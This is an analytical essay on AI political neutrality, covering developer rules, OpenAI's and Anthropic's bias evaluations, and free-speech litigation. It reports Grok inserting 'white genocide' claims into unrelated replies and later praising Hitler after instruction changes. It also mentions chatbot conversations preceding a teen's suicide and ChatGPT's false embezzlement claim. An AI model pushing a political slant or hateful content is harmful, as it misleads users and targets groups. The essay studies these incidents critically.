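Developers wrote their own rules before the government did. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda, including by emphasizing facts selectively, leaving out certain viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial topics. By default, a model should describe the significant views on a contested question fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. But it should state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

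Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. If asked for its opinion, it can decline to give one while acknowledging that it has one. It should be able to make the best case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms the position's supporters would accept. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly.

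Both companies combine rules about aim with rules about procedure. OpenAI's ban on pursuing an agenda and an honesty rule in Anthropic's constitution both concern aim. The honesty rule counts it as deception if Claude intentionally creates a false impression through selective framing. A model that leaves out job losses because its training text rarely mentioned them doesn't break these two rules, but it does break the rules about procedure, which require it to cover the significant views or give balanced information.

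### Two tests of even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts written by its researchers on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions of a question, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On immigration, one user might ask how border policy works, while another might demand to know why the government is letting the country be invaded.

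A GPT-5 model then graded each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political anger;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user hadn't requested this;
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. The GPT-5 models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of the answers more than charged conservative questions did.

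The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed any sign of political bias. This number is less reassuring than it looks, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. Suppose 1% of responses concern political topics. (The real proportion may be quite different.) Then the share of political responses that show bias could be as high as

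0.01% / 1% = 1%

which is still low, but a hundred times higher than the published figure.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes Anthropic's test, which follows the paired-request method that Amayuelas and colleagues later used. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, for tasks such as persuasive essays and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped equally well with both sides.

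Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. All of these models are now old. Anthropic used its own model as the judge, though Anthropic's models did not get the top scores.

The judge also recorded how often each model acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. It is unclear whether a higher rate is better, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's arguments in it.

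Both tests measure neutrality of procedure. OpenAI applies one set of criteria to every answer, and Anthropic checks directly that a model gives the two sides the same help. Neither company measured whether readers changed their minds, so the tests don't cover neutrality of effect. They don't cover neutrality of aim either, since a model secretly trying to help one party could pass if its answers looked even-handed.

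A model can also pass one test of procedure and do poorly on another. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's paired prompts, but Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that it gave more priority and more words to libertarian and left-wing arguments in answer to plain questions. These results are compatible, because a model can argue either side equally well on request and still favour some arguments when it isn't asked to take a side. The second test is more relevant to users who ask plain questions.

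### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, xAI's Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, the social network that xAI owns. The source of a model's slant is often hard to identify, but in this case xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing the instructions so that people could see later changes.

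In early July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims, but it mainly blamed other instructions, which had told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As with Gemini's Vikings, whoever chose the instructions presumably did not intend everything that resulted.

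A smaller incident that week shows a more direct connection between Elon Musk's decision and Grok's answer. A user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic" response and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates, which Musk often posts about.

*The New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions and published the results that September. By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while its answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. A deliberate attempt to change a model's politics can therefore move some answers in the opposite direction, and the resulting slant reflects both the intended change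 and what the model had already learned.

Grok's instructions are an awkward case for the executive order. They are a very clear example of intentional encoding, but because xAI had published them, it could argue that the judgments in them were readily accessible to users. Someone reading Grok's reply on X would have had to know to look for the instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code. If a competitor's model had picked up a slant from its training text, the competitor would have had no such instructions to publish, and its users would have known less about the slant.

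### Whether a model's output is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to control speech, so any rule about the political content of AI output raises the question of whether that output is speech, and whose. Legal protection has sometimes depended on something like communicative intent. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), the Supreme Court protected a student's display of an upside-down American flag with a peace symbol taped to it as expression, because he intended to convey a message and viewers were likely to understand it. Those conditions resemble Grice's, but the court applied them to conduct, and written or spoken words normally count as speech without this test.

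Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024, following months of conversations with the company's chatbots. She argued that the product was dangerously designed. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the conversations because people have a right to receive speech whatever its source. Garcia's lawyers answered that a chatbot's output is not speech because it lacks expressive intent.

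In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a final ruling on whether such output is speech.

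The company's argument starts from the listener's right to hear things. On that view a chatbot needs no intentions, and it would be enough that its users find its answers informative. Garcia's argument starts from a speaker's freedom to express herself, which requires that somebody be the speaker. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised a version of this problem in 2024, in a case about social media. She asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI system to remove hateful posts and leaves it to decide which posts are hateful.

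In the same month as Conway's ruling, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case without needing to decide whether ChatGPT had meant anything. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after a journalist received ChatGPT output falsely stating that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court considered whether a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact, given the warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and whether OpenAI had been at fault.

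Because they concern political opinions, neutrality rules could make the question more pressing than these cases did. In July 2026, EFF and other groups opposed a Federal Trade Commission proposal on the accuracy of AI systems. EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the commission an arbiter of AI outputs, and said the groups oppose government efforts to "dictate what private speakers may say". The GSA clause is easier to defend against this objection because the government is choosing what to buy for its own use.

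A developer's claim to be a speaker is most plausible when it has made a specific choice, as xAI did with its instructions for Grok, and weaker when its model picked up a slant by accident. A court that based protection on the developer's expression could therefore give the most protection to deliberate slants, which the executive order was meant to keep out of government.
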